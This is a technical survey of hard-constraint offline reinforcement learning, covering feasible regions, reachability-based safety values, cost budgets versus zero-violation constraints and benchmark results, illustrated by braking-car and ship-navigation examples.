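# Hard-constraint offline reinforcement learning with reachability and learned feasible regions

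## Hard safety constraints and learning from logged data

In reinforcement learning, a program called a controller observes the state of a system, picks an action, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts its behavior to increase its total reward. Offline reinforcement learning trains the controller on a fixed dataset of past operation, with no further contact with the system during training. The hard-constraint version also requires that the finished controller never let the system enter a forbidden state. This is difficult because the controller can't practice on the system during training.

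Medicine shows why one might learn only from logged data. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a partially trained program cannot be allowed to treat patients, but hospitals already hold treatment histories in which physicians chose the actions. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) make a similar case for industrial control and self-driving cars in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*. They also note that offline training has the advantage that only the final policy has to be safe, because nothing runs on the real system during training.

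### States, actions and logged transitions

A state $s$ is a list of numbers that describes the system well enough to predict what comes next. For a car approaching a wall, distance and speed are enough. At each time step, the controller picks an action $a$, such as a braking force, and the system moves to a next state $s'$. A reward $r$ scores the step for task performance. The controller's policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards along a trajectory, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1.

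Each logged transition is a tuple $(s, a, s', r, c)$, where the cost $c$ is zero if the step respects the safety constraint and positive if it breaks it. The behavior policy that produced the log may well be a mixture, for example of several drivers or successive versions of a controller. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the behavior policy is unknown and that the log contains both safe and unsafe trajectories. The second assumption is convenient, but many real logs will not meet it.

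The support of the behavior policy is the set of states and actions to which it gives positive probability. Most problems in offline learning come from states and actions outside this set.

### Why unlogged actions cause errors

A policy that merely copied the log would do about as well as the log. To do better, the algorithm has to work out what would have happened if the driver had braked later, or harder. Levine and colleagues call these counterfactual queries. The usual tool for answering them is the action value $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Q-learning, the standard way of fitting it, moves $Q(s,a)$ toward the target

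$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

The reward and the next state come from the log, but the maximum covers every possible action $a'$, including those that nobody took in $s'$. For those actions, the neural network's estimate of $Q$ has no data to support it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the maximum selects an action whose value the network has overestimated, and the target then carries the error back to earlier states.

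This selection effect is strong even when the guesses are unbiased. Suppose ten unlogged actions are all worth 0, and the network's guesses have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of the ten guesses is about 1.5 on average, and the target uses that one.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named the problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They trained a standard algorithm, DDPG, to control a simulated hopping robot using three kinds of fixed data: a varied log of a million steps with a lot of random exploration, the experience of a second DDPG agent that was learning at the same time, and a million transitions from an already trained expert. In all three cases, the offline learner did much worse than the agent that produced the data. In the second case, a large gap appeared in every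 trial even though both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. With expert data, the learner soon drifted to non-expert actions that it had overrated, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

An offline learner that overrates an action can't correct its estimate by trying the action and getting a poor result, as an online learner would.

A learned policy can drift from the logged data in the states it visits as well as the actions it takes. A small mistake takes it to a state slightly outside the data, where its next choice is less reliable, so mistakes can compound. Levine and colleagues give the standard bound for a policy that imitates correct action labels with error rate $\epsilon$ over $H$ steps. The expected number of mistakes can grow as $H^2\epsilon$ when the labels cover only logged states, but as $H\epsilon$ when someone also labels the states that the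 new policy visits. For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 1000$, ignoring a constant factor, the bound is 1 mistake with the extra labels and 1000 without them. The larger bound is uninformative because the policy takes only 1000 steps.

The standard remedies for poor value estimates of unlogged actions are to keep the policy close to the behavior policy or to make the value estimates conservative (*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, 2025). Implicit Q-learning, which many safe methods build on, fits its values using only logged actions, so those poor estimates never enter the training target.

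### The braking car

A violation function $h(s)$ assigns each state a number that is at most 0 if the state satisfies the constraint and above 0 if it violates it, though parts of the control literature use the opposite sign. For example, a car at speed $v$, a distance $d$ from a wall, can brake at no more than 5 m/s² and must not reach the wall while still moving. Here $h(s) = -d$ works because it is negative before the car reaches the wall and positive once the car has passed the wall's position. Zheng and colleagues derive the cost from the same function, as $c(s) = \max(h(s), 0)$.

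The hard constraint requires $h(s_t) \le 0$ at every step $t$ of every trajectory. The more common soft constraint only requires the expected total cost to stay below a chosen limit.

Under full braking the car needs $v^2/(2 \times 5)$ meters to stop, so it can stop in time only if $v^2 \le 10d$. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), which uses emergency braking as a test problem, gives the general form $v^2 \le 2|a_{\max}|d$, with $a_{\max}$ the strongest deceleration. At 20 m/s the boundary lies at 40 m:

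| Distance at 20 m/s | $h(s)$ | Cost now | Result of full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | −50 | 0 | stops 10 m short |
| 40 m | −40 | 0 | stops just at the wall |
| 30 m | −30 | 0 | hits the wall at 10 m/s, two seconds later |

At 30 m the car has not crashed and $h$ is well below zero, but a crash is certain. This state is safe but infeasible, because it satisfies the constraint now but no policy can avoid violating it later. The feasible region is the set of states from which some policy can avoid violation forever. For the car, it is exactly the set where $v^2 \le 10d$. The safety value expresses this distinction as a number, the worst future value of $h$ under the best continuation.

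A state is feasible if some policy keeps the car safe from there, but other policies may still crash. At 50 m the car is feasible with only 10 m to spare, and half a second of coasting uses that up. A policy that holds its speed crashes from every state in which the car is moving toward the wall. Each policy therefore has its own feasible region, the states from which it stays safe. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) defines feasibility this way. The largest feasible region contains every policy's region. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shows a braking policy whose region is small after 50 training steps and much larger after 10,000.

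Forbidding only the actions that lead to a violation on the next step is not enough, as Yang and colleagues illustrate with a car-following example. If the only requirement is a positive gap at the next time step, a car can meet it while going far too fast, because the cars do not touch immediately. Some steps later, every available action ends in a collision. Looking further ahead helps only if it is far enough. In their braking task, a controller that planned five steps ahead, with no constraint on the plan's final state, still drove into a state from which it could not stop.

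The feasible region avoids this problem. From any state inside it, at least one action leads to another state inside it, a property control theorists call control invariance. A policy that always picks such an action will never violate the constraint. Checking the next step is therefore enough to guarantee safety over the entire future, provided that the region's boundary is known.

### What the log shows of the boundary

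The cost column in the table is zero in all three rows, so a program that learned to classify states as safe or unsafe by their logged cost would put the car at 30 m in the same class as the car at 50 m. The evidence that 30 m is too close is the crash, logged two seconds later. The algorithm has to propagate that information back through the transitions in between, much as Q-learning does with rewards.

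That brings back extrapolation error, with the sign reversed. To decide whether a state is feasible, the algorithm looks for the action with the smallest future violation, so it takes a minimum where reward learning takes a maximum. Zheng and colleagues warn that taking a minimum over unlogged actions leads to severe underestimation. Suppose that the drivers in the log never braked harder than 3 m/s². No logged stop from 20 m/s is then shorter than about 67 m, and the network has to extrapolate the effect of full braking. If it estimates that full braking stops the car in 25 m, the algorithm classifies the state at 30 m as feasible. An overestimated reward may only reduce performance, but this error marks a state as safe when a crash is certain.

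An algorithm can also make the opposite error. If it relied only on what the drivers did, it would put the boundary at 67 m and exclude 27 m of usable road.

### The DSRL benchmark

Most papers in this field report results on DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which was released with *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023). It contains more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks. Safety-Gymnasium supplies 21 tasks, in which simple robots reach goals, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles, and simulated bodies such as a cheetah or an ant run or swim. Bullet-Safety-Gym supplies eight shorter running and circling tasks for a ball, a car, a drone and an ant. The other nine come from MetaDrive, a driving simulator that assigns a cost to collisions, leaving the road and speeding. For the robot tasks, Liu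 and colleagues trained a range of online safe-learning algorithms under varying cost limits, pooled the trajectories, and thinned them out where many had similar reward and cost. For MetaDrive, they used a rule-based driver set to different levels of aggressiveness. The logs therefore contain both risky and careful behavior. They include a cost for each step but no $h(s)$, so a method that needs $h$ has to construct it.

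Two scores summarize a policy. Normalized return places its average return on a scale where 0 is the lowest recorded return for the task and 1 the highest, though a policy can score outside that range. Normalized cost is the average total cost of an episode divided by the cost limit, and 1 or less counts as safe. Liu and colleagues averaged over three limits per task (20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium; 10, 20 and 40 for the other two suites). Zheng and colleagues used a single, stricter limit of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere, on 26 tasks. Keswani and colleagues kept those limits and used three training runs with 20 test episodes each. On one task in which a car-like robot drives to a goal, Zheng and colleagues report a normalized return of 0.35 and a normalized cost of 1.54 for plain imitation of the log, compared with 0.49 and 0.83 for their own method, FISOR. With a limit of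 10, FISOR's average cost is 8.3 per episode, which counts as safe even though the policy still violates the constraint.

### The decisions in order

According to Keswani and colleagues, the two main design choices are how to represent the constraint and how to extract a policy from the learned values. Delivering a working controller involves a few more choices.

1. Is an occasional violation tolerable? If so, a cost budget may be enough. If not, the constraint has to hold at every step and the method needs some form of $h(s)$. Where the log carries no safety labels at all, the constraint itself has to be inferred from what the demonstrators avoided.
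2. How should the boundary of the feasible region come out of the log? One route estimates the safety value. Another learns a control barrier function, which is non-negative on a safe set and whose rate of change the controller can influence so that the system stays there.
3. What should the policy do on each side of the boundary? Inside, it can pursue reward as long as it does not leave. At 30 m and 20 m/s reward hardly matters any more, and hitting the wall at 10 m/s is better than hitting it at 20.
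4. How should the learned values become a policy that picks actions, while staying close enough to the log for those values to mean anything? Keswani and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this step can affect performance as much as the value learning does.
5. What should the method assume where the log is thin? Careful drivers may leave a log with no crash and no near miss in it. Treating everything unfamiliar as unsafe is one answer, and it gives up performance wherever the unfamiliar was harmless.
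6. What test would count as evidence that the policy keeps the constraint? For a hard constraint an average over episodes is too weak, because a single crash among many clean runs can disappear into it.

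## Choosing between a cost budget and zero violation

Most work on safe reinforcement learning uses the soft constraint, with a budget $l$ for the expected total cost:

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t)\Big] \le l.$$

Offline methods also limit how far $\pi$ may deviate from the behavior policy. The hard constraint requires $h(s_t) \le 0$ at every step, with no sum or expectation. Zheng and colleagues classify even a per-step limit $c(s_t) \le w$ as soft when $w$ is positive, because it still allows some violation.

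### What a budget permits

Suppose each violating step has a cost of 1, the budget is 10, and there is no discounting. A policy that violates the constraint for 10 steps in every episode meets the budget. So does a policy that has no violations in nine episodes out of ten and 100 violating steps in the other one.

The second pattern occurs in practice. *Saute RL* (2022) reports the spread of episode costs as well as the average for a simulated car driving to a goal. One baseline, CVaR-L, had an average cost of 1.02 per episode during training. At least 90% of its episodes had no cost, but the 99% quantile was 39, so about one episode in a hundred had a cost of 39 or more. With a cost limit of 10, the baseline's average normalized cost would be about 0.1.

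Discounting loosens the budget further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at step 300 is weighted by only 0.05, so a late crash adds little to a policy's discounted cost.

Some stricter constraints still allow violations. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an "almost surely" cumulative constraint, under which every trajectory must stay within the budget. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a probabilistic constraint, under which the system stays in the safe set for the whole horizon with probability at least $1-\delta$. The example policy with ten violating steps in every episode satisfies the almost-sure budget of 10 but fails the probabilistic constraint for any $\delta$ below 1. The example policy with one terrible episode in ten fails the almost-sure budget but satisfies the probabilistic constraint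 at $\delta = 0.1$.

A small enough expected-cost budget guarantees a low probability of violation. If each violating step has a cost of 1, the probability of any violation is at most the expected undiscounted cost, so under a budget of 0.01, at least 99% of episodes have no violations. A budget of 10 gives no such guarantee.

### The Lagrangian form

The usual way to solve the budget problem is to put a price on cost. Let $V_r^\pi(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ and $V_c^\pi(s)$ the expected future cost, which a neural network called the cost critic estimates. The Lagrangian form is

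$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[V_r^\pi(s) - \lambda\,(V_c^\pi(s) - l)\big].$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the reward the policy gives up per unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy with $\lambda$ fixed and updating $\lambda$, which increases if the cost exceeds $l$ and decreases if the cost is below $l$.

The standard update of $\lambda$ tends to oscillate. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains this in terms of control theory. The update is integral control, meaning that $\lambda$ accumulates past excess cost, so it is still high when the policy gets back under the budget, and the policy overcorrects. The paper adds terms that respond to the current excess and its trend, and reports the best results at the time on Safety Gym, an online benchmark. The gain may not be robust,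 since *Saute RL* found no significant difference from an ordinary Lagrangian method even after a lot of tuning. On the car task, the average cost was 13.72 with the extra terms and 16.65 without, but the 99% quantile was higher with them, at 83 compared with 64.

Computing the multiplier exactly does not help either. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) show that for a fixed policy with expected cost $C$ and budget $l$, the best multiplier is 0 when $C < l$ and the largest allowed value when $C > l$. With a budget of 10, a change in expected cost from 9.9 to 10.1 moves the multiplier from 0 to its maximum, even if the cost estimate is perfect. Their method makes the penalty change continuously with cost, and the penalty can start before the average cost reaches the budget.

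A large multiplier can also destabilize training. In *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026), two Lagrangian baselines were trained to drive simulated vehicles. $\lambda$ grew quickly after safety violations, and because it directly scales the policy gradient, the gradients exploded and the critic's loss oscillated. That comparison used a single random seed, but the problem is reported often enough that new update rules keep appearing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a disturbance-rejecting controller from engineering, and *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) stabilizes the multiplier with an augmented Lagrangian.

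All of these methods train online, so the algorithm can run its policy and count the violations. An offline algorithm has only the cost critic's estimate. If the critic underestimates the cost of unlogged actions, $\lambda$ falls toward zero while the true cost is over budget, and nothing during training reveals the violation. Zheng and colleagues add that the reward critic, the cost critic and the policy depend on one another during training, so small errors in one spread to the others.

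### Why a budget of zero fails

In theory, a cost budget can express a hard constraint. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) sets the cost to 1 whenever $h(s) > 0$ and has the policy maximize reward with a total cost of exactly zero. The obvious approach is to use an existing soft-constraint method with the budget set to $l = 0$.

With a cost budget of $l = 0$, any positive cost raises the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, and nothing lowers it again because the true cost is never negative. The bound on constraint violation that Yu and colleagues prove also doesn't apply, since it assumes that some policy has a cost strictly below the budget, and no policy can have a cost below zero.

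Dropping the multiplier and using the cost critic to identify the feasible region doesn't solve the problem. Since $V_c$ cannot be negative, the condition $V_c(s) \le 0$ holds only when $V_c(s) = 0$, and a neural network almost never outputs exactly zero. For the braking car at 20 m/s, the best achievable cost is zero at both 50 m and 60 m, so an estimate of 0.01 at either distance is very accurate but still marks the state as infeasible. The safety value is −10 at 50 m and −20 at 60 m, so with an error of half a meter both values stay negative and both states are still classified as feasible.

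A small positive cutoff may not fix the problem. Zheng and colleagues tried 0.001 on a toy problem in which a vehicle has to reach a goal while avoiding two hazards, using 100,000 transitions, half from a trained policy and half from a random one. The region that the cost critic marked as infeasible was still large and inaccurate, while the safety value recovered the true boundary well. A larger cutoff accepts states from which a violation is unavoidable but far off. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a cost of 1, a cutoff of 0.05 accepts a state whose only violation is 300 steps ahead.

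They then made the same substitution in FISOR on eight benchmark tasks:

| Task | Return, safety value | Return, cost value | Normalized cost, safety value | Normalized cost, cost value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntRun | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| BallRun | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| CarRun | 0.73 | −0.33 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| DroneRun | 0.30 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 5.12 |
| AntCircle | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
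| BallCircle | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| CarCircle | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 2.16 |
| DroneCircle | 0.48 | −0.21 | 0.00 | 0.26 |

The return fell on every task. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to conservatism, since a policy that treats almost every state as unsafe stops pursuing reward. That fits the result on CarRun, where the cost also fell to zero, but not those on DroneRun and CarCircle, where the policy got worse at the task and also broke the cost limit. This is probably because a policy trained to minimize cost follows the critic's errors wherever the true differences in cost are tiny.

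FISOR uses the logged cost to set $h$ to −1 for a safe step and 25 for a violating one, so the cost-budget and zero-violation versions learn from the same safety labels. Unlike a sum of costs, the safety value is the worst step's $h$ and can be negative.

### Choosing the limit

A designer who accepts a positive cost budget still has to choose its size. Zheng and colleagues tested several soft-constraint methods at three cost limits in three environments and found most of them highly sensitive to the limit. In some cases a smaller limit led to a higher final cost. FISOR avoids this problem because it takes no limit, though it has other settings that affect how cautious it is. Zheng and colleagues used the same settings for all 26 of their benchmark tasks.

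Published figures suggest that a limit can also have hardly any effect. On CarGoal1, where a car-like robot drives to a goal, Zheng and colleagues report that the offline Lagrangian method BCQ-Lag has a normalized cost of 2.76 at a limit of 10, or 27.6 per episode. A policy with that same cost per episode would average a normalized cost of 0.81 under the DSRL benchmark's looser limits of 20, 40 and 80. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) reprints the benchmark's own figure, which is 0.78. For the harder version of the task, the same calculation gives 1.38 and the published figure is 1.44. The match is poor on some other tasks (1.29 calculated against 2.13 published on CarButton2), and the two sets of runs may differ in other ways. Still, BCQ-Lag seems to have behaved much the same on the two CarGoal tasks whatever limit it was given, and the looser limits made the easier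 task look safe.

This matters more offline than online, because an engineer with only logged data cannot try different limits in a simulator until the measured cost is acceptable.

### The case for a budget

Zero violation is sometimes the wrong requirement, most clearly when noise can cause violations under any policy. Suppose a drone has a 0.1% chance on each step of being pushed over a boundary by a gust, whatever the controller does. Over 1000 steps, 63% of flights will cross the boundary at least once. No policy satisfies the hard constraint, so the exact feasible region is empty and the designer can't use it to compare policies. With a cost budget, the designer can still distinguish a policy that crosses once per flight from one that crosses fifty times. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that disturbances and probabilistic constraints are difficult for FISOR.

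Some violations are also mild, and experts accept them. In the shipping data that Brahmanage and Kumar use, vessels with human captains spend 30% of their time steps within 555 meters of another ship. A rule that forbade this might leave ships with no route through a crowded strait.

FISOR's hard constraint can also lower reward without improving safety. On CarRun, a soft-constraint method called COptiDICE reached a return of 0.92 with zero cost, while FISOR reached 0.73 with a normalized cost of 0.14. This result is not a reason to prefer COptiDICE in general, because it incurred 11 times the permitted cost on BallRun.

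### Reachability with a budget

The arguments for a cost budget concern which constraint to impose, while most of the arguments against it concern Lagrangian methods, which are only one way to enforce that constraint. Brahmanage and Kumar keep the budget but enforce it with a version of the feasible region instead.

Let $V_C^*(s)$ be the lowest expected discounted cost that any policy can achieve from $s$, and $Q_C^*(s,a)$ the same quantity when the first action is $a$. For a budget $\delta$, they define a set of states and a set of actions:

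$$S_P(\delta) = \{s : V_C^*(s) \le \delta\}, \qquad A_P(s,\delta) = \{a : Q_C^*(s,a) \le \delta\}.$$

A state belongs to the first set if some policy starting there can keep its cumulative cost within $\delta$. Every such state has at least one action that stays within the budget, namely the one with the lowest cumulative cost. The condition resembles the zero-budget test that failed, but a critic error of 0.01 hardly matters when $\delta$ is 5 or 10.

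The budget then becomes part of the state, and the controller updates it at each step. If the system is deterministic, the new budget after incurring cost $c$ is $\delta' = (\delta - c)/\gamma$, where dividing by $\gamma$ restates the remainder in terms of the next step. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that choosing only actions that fit within the current budget is then equivalent to meeting the original budget, at least for deterministic policies.

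When transitions are random, subtracting each incurred cost from the budget no longer guarantees that the expected total cost stays within it. Suppose the budget is 5 and there is no discounting. An action has no immediate cost but leads with equal probability to a good state, where the minimum future cost is 0, or a bad state, where it is 10. The minimum expected cost is 5, so the action is within budget. Subtracting its immediate cost leaves a budget of 5 in either state. The policy may then incur a cost of 5 in the good state to gain more reward, but it can't avoid a cost of 10 in the bad state. The expected cost is then 7.5, which exceeds the budget.

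Their update rule instead gives each next state what it needs, plus whatever slack was left over:

$$\delta' = V_C^*(s') + \frac{\delta - Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

In the example the slack is zero, so the new budget is 0 in the good state and 10 in the bad one, and the average is 5 as required. In general, the immediate cost plus the discounted expected new budget always equals $\delta$, because $Q_C^*(s,a) = c + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_C^*(s')]$. From this, Brahmanage and Kumar prove that any policy restricted to affordable actions keeps its expected cost within the original budget, if that budget was achievable to begin with. However, the rule can exclude some policies that would also have met the budget.

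The constraint is still soft. The controller's cost allowance rises after unlucky outcomes, and in the example half of all episodes incur a total cost of twice the nominal budget.

### The algorithm and its tests

The offline algorithm, BCRL, first learns $V_C^*$ and $Q_C^*$ from the log with implicit Q-learning, ignoring reward. Next, it gives each logged transition a budget drawn at random between $Q_C^*(s,a)$ and the largest possible cost, and computes the following budget from the update rule. Because each budget is large enough to cover its transition, every transition can be used for training. Finally, BCRL runs ordinary reward learning on the enlarged states. It needs no multiplier, and one trained policy works for any budget. Training took between 7 and 18 minutes on a single graphics card, compared with two to three hours for some competing methods.

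The implementation differs from the theorem in two ways. First, it does not explicitly forbid actions that the budget cannot cover. The policy's training data contains no such pairings of action and budget, and Brahmanage and Kumar rely on offline learning's tendency to stay near its data. Second, the running controller sets its budget $\delta$ by a different formula, which spreads the unused allowance evenly over the remaining steps and converts the result to a discounted sum. With an allowance of 20 in a 1000-step episode, $\delta$ starts at about 2 and rises to about 4 by the halfway point if the controller has incurred no cost. If the controller exceeds its allowance, $\delta$ turns negative, which never happens in training. The proof does not cover this formula, so the evidence for the controller is experimental.

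In a small grid world, where linear programming gives the exact optimum, the method met the cost constraint in every test and earned only slightly less reward than the optimum. The gap closed as the moves became less random. These tests used a known model and explicitly removed actions that the budget did not allow. On the DSRL benchmark, the learned version kept its average normalized cost at or below 1 on all 38 tasks, but costs can vary widely around these averages. On PointButton1, the average is 0.79 with a spread of ±2.10.

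The results depend heavily on the settings. Raising the parameter that controls how optimistic the cost critic is from 0.2 to 0.4 lowered the normalized cost on DroneRun from 0.54 to 0, but raised it on BallRun from 0.07 to 3.79. In Brahmanage and Kumar's experiments, stopping the cost critic's training at 80% raised the normalized cost on CarCircle1 from 0.50 to 1.72, though they call the effect of early stopping minor. Someone with only logged data would struggle to notice either problem before deployment.

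The maritime test is closer to a real use. It draws on two years of position records from the Singapore Strait, about 125,000 trajectories of tankers and cargo ships. The controller steers one ship in a simulator while the others replay their recorded paths. It earns a reward for reaching its destination and pays a cost of 1 for each step within 555 meters of another vessel. Brahmanage and Kumar tested on the most congested fifth of the scenarios:

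| Controller | Time steps at close quarters | Trips that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Human captains (recorded) | 30% | 100% |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% |

CAPS, LSPC and CCAC are other offline methods that accept a cost budget. CCAC kept its distance from other ships best but never reached the goal, so cost can't be judged without the arrival rate. BCRL's improvement over the captains is small, with a spread of 3 percentage points across runs, and its ship missed the goal in about one trip in eight. The other ships also can't react to it, as a real captain would expect them to. Brahmanage and Kumar describe the close-quarters measure, which doesn't require a collision, as a coarse indicator of risk. That is a good reason to use a budget here, but it doesn't show that the controller is safe to put on a tanker.

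### How to choose

A cost budget makes sense when two violations are twice as bad as one, as with wear on a machine or minutes of excess noise. If the first violation ends the episode or injures someone, the constraint should hold at every step, because a low average over episodes can still include such violations.

A cumulative quantity can still have a hard limit. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charger before its battery runs out. An expected-cost budget would let the battery run out on some trips as long as the car had charge to spare on others. The better formulation adds the energy used so far to the state and sets $h$ to that total minus the battery's capacity, which makes the limit an ordinary hard constraint. *Saute RL* is built on this method, which works for any budget that every episode must respect. The method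 does not automatically transfer to logged data. When Zheng and colleagues combined *Saute RL* with a standard offline learner, the average normalized cost was above 3 in all three benchmark suites.

The choice also depends on whether zero violation is attainable. If even the safest trajectories in the log contain violations, either the constraint is too strict for the system or the log lacks the data needed to learn how to satisfy it, and a hard-constraint method will probably classify most of the state space as infeasible. For noisy systems, a probabilistic constraint may work better than either a cost budget or zero violation, since it limits how many episodes contain a violation.

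Finally, a budget needs a justified limit. A battery's capacity or a noise ordinance's limit in minutes can provide one, but there is no good reason to let a robot hit 10 obstacles per episode rather than 5. An arbitrary limit has to be tuned, which takes the trial runs that offline learning was meant to avoid. Many systems will need both kinds of constraint. For example, a ship's controller could have a budget for coming close to other vessels and a hard constraint against collision.

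## Defining the safety value and the feasible region

A hard constraint needs a score that one bad step can decide, however good the other steps are. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, scores a trajectory by its worst moment, which is the largest value that $h$ takes at any step. It then looks for the policy that makes the worst moment as mild as possible:

$$V_h(s) = \min_\pi \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s.$$

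$Q_h(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the first action is $a$. A state is feasible exactly when $V_h(s) \le 0$.

For the braking car with $h = -d$, the best policy is full braking, and $h$ is highest when the car stops, so $V_h = v^2/10 - d$. At 20 m/s, $V_h$ is −10 at 50 m from the wall, 0 at 40 m and +10 at 30 m, where the car would stop 10 m beyond the wall if it could pass through. The magnitude of $V_h$ is a margin in meters.

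The method takes its name from the partial differential equation that $V_h$ satisfies in continuous time. Conventional solvers need a model of the system and compute $V_h$ on a grid of states. The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical limit at roughly six variables. Offline methods replace the grid with a neural network and the model with logged transitions, so they need a formula relating the value of one state to the value of the next.

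### The undiscounted recursion

The worst moment of a trajectory is either now or later. If transitions are deterministic, it follows that

$$V_h(s) = \max\{h(s),\ \min_a V_h(s')\}, \qquad Q_h(s,a) = \max\{h(s),\ \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a')\}.$$

Functions other than the true safety value also satisfy these equations. Suppose a car is parked 10 m from the wall and can only stay there. Its true value is −10. The next state is the same as the current one, so the recursion is $V = \max\{-10, V\}$, and every number from −10 upward solves it. If the network starts with an estimate of 5, the parked car counts as infeasible and no update will correct that. A constant larger than any value of $h$ solves the recursion in every state.

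These spurious solutions are all conservative, meaning that they never fall below the true safety value. For any solution $V$, a policy that always picks the action with the lowest $V$ follows a trajectory along which $V$ never rises and is at least $h$ at every step. $V(s)$ is therefore at least the largest $h$ on that trajectory, which is at least the true safety value. An algorithm that converged exactly to a spurious solution would not accept any infeasible state, but it might reject every feasible one.

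Ordinary Q-learning avoids this problem because its update is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the largest difference between any two candidate functions by at most a fixed factor below 1. A contraction has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting point. The undiscounted safety recursion is not a contraction, because its maximum leaves the difference between two candidates unchanged when both lie above $h$.

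### The discounted operator

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a discount factor that makes the update a contraction:

$$Q_h(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\ \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a')\}.$$

One interpretation is that the episode ends at each step with probability $1-\gamma$, and when it ends, the current $h$ is the final score. For the parked car, the equation becomes $V = -10(1-\gamma) + \gamma\max\{-10, V\}$, whose only solution is −10.

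FISOR and the method of Keswani and colleagues both fit this operator to logged data. Each update over all states multiplies the remaining error by $\gamma$, so a hundredfold reduction takes about 460 updates at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 4,600 at $\gamma = 0.999$.

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true $Q_h$. For any smaller $\gamma$, it never exceeds the true value, because the operator averages the worst value of $h$ with the current one, which can't be larger. Discounting therefore errs in the opposite direction from the spurious solutions. It can mark an infeasible state as feasible, which is the worse mistake for a hard constraint, but it never marks a feasible state as infeasible.

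### Building $h$ from a binary cost

Because the DSRL logs contain no $h$, Zheng and colleagues label each safe step −1 and each violating step $M = 25$. The exact safety value is then −1 if some policy can avoid violation and 25 if none can. Keswani and colleagues reuse these numbers and note the lower limit of −1. An exact value of −1 does not show how close a feasible state is to the boundary.

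Zheng and colleagues chose $M = 25$ because their method worked best when the network's average prediction of $V_h$ was close to 0, which an engineer can check without running the policy. Without discounting, the average is 0 when a fraction $1/(M+1)$ of the logged states is infeasible, or about 4% for $M = 25$. If half the logged states were infeasible, the same rule would give $M = 1$, which would make the discounting error much worse.

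### The error from discounting

Consider a state from which violation is unavoidable and $k$ steps away. At the violation itself the discounted value is $M$. One step earlier $h$ is −1, so the operator gives

$$V_k = -(1-\gamma) + \gamma V_{k-1}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad V_k + 1 = \gamma\,(V_{k-1} + 1).$$

Starting from $V_0 = M$, this leads to

$$V_k = \gamma^k (M+1) - 1.$$

The true value is $M$ for every $k$, but the discounted value falls toward −1 as $k$ grows. It reaches 0 when $k = \ln(M+1)/\ln(1/\gamma)$, and from there on the state counts as feasible although a violation is certain. With $\gamma = 0.99$:

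| Steps to an unavoidable violation | Value with $M = 25$ | Value with $M = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.27 | 0.64 |
| 60 | 13.23 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 8.52 | −0.27 |
| 300 | 0.28 | −0.90 |
| 400 | −0.53 | −0.96 |

The mistake begins at $k = 325$ for $M = 25$ and at $k = 69$ for $M = 1$. In practice it begins sooner, because at 300 steps the value is only 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 25, so a small fitting error can change its sign.

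Raising $M$ is an inefficient way to extend the limit, since each doubling of $M+1$ adds only 69 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. Covering 1000 steps would require an $M$ of about 23,000. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 while keeping $M$ at 25 extends the limit from 325 to 3,257 steps but slows convergence.

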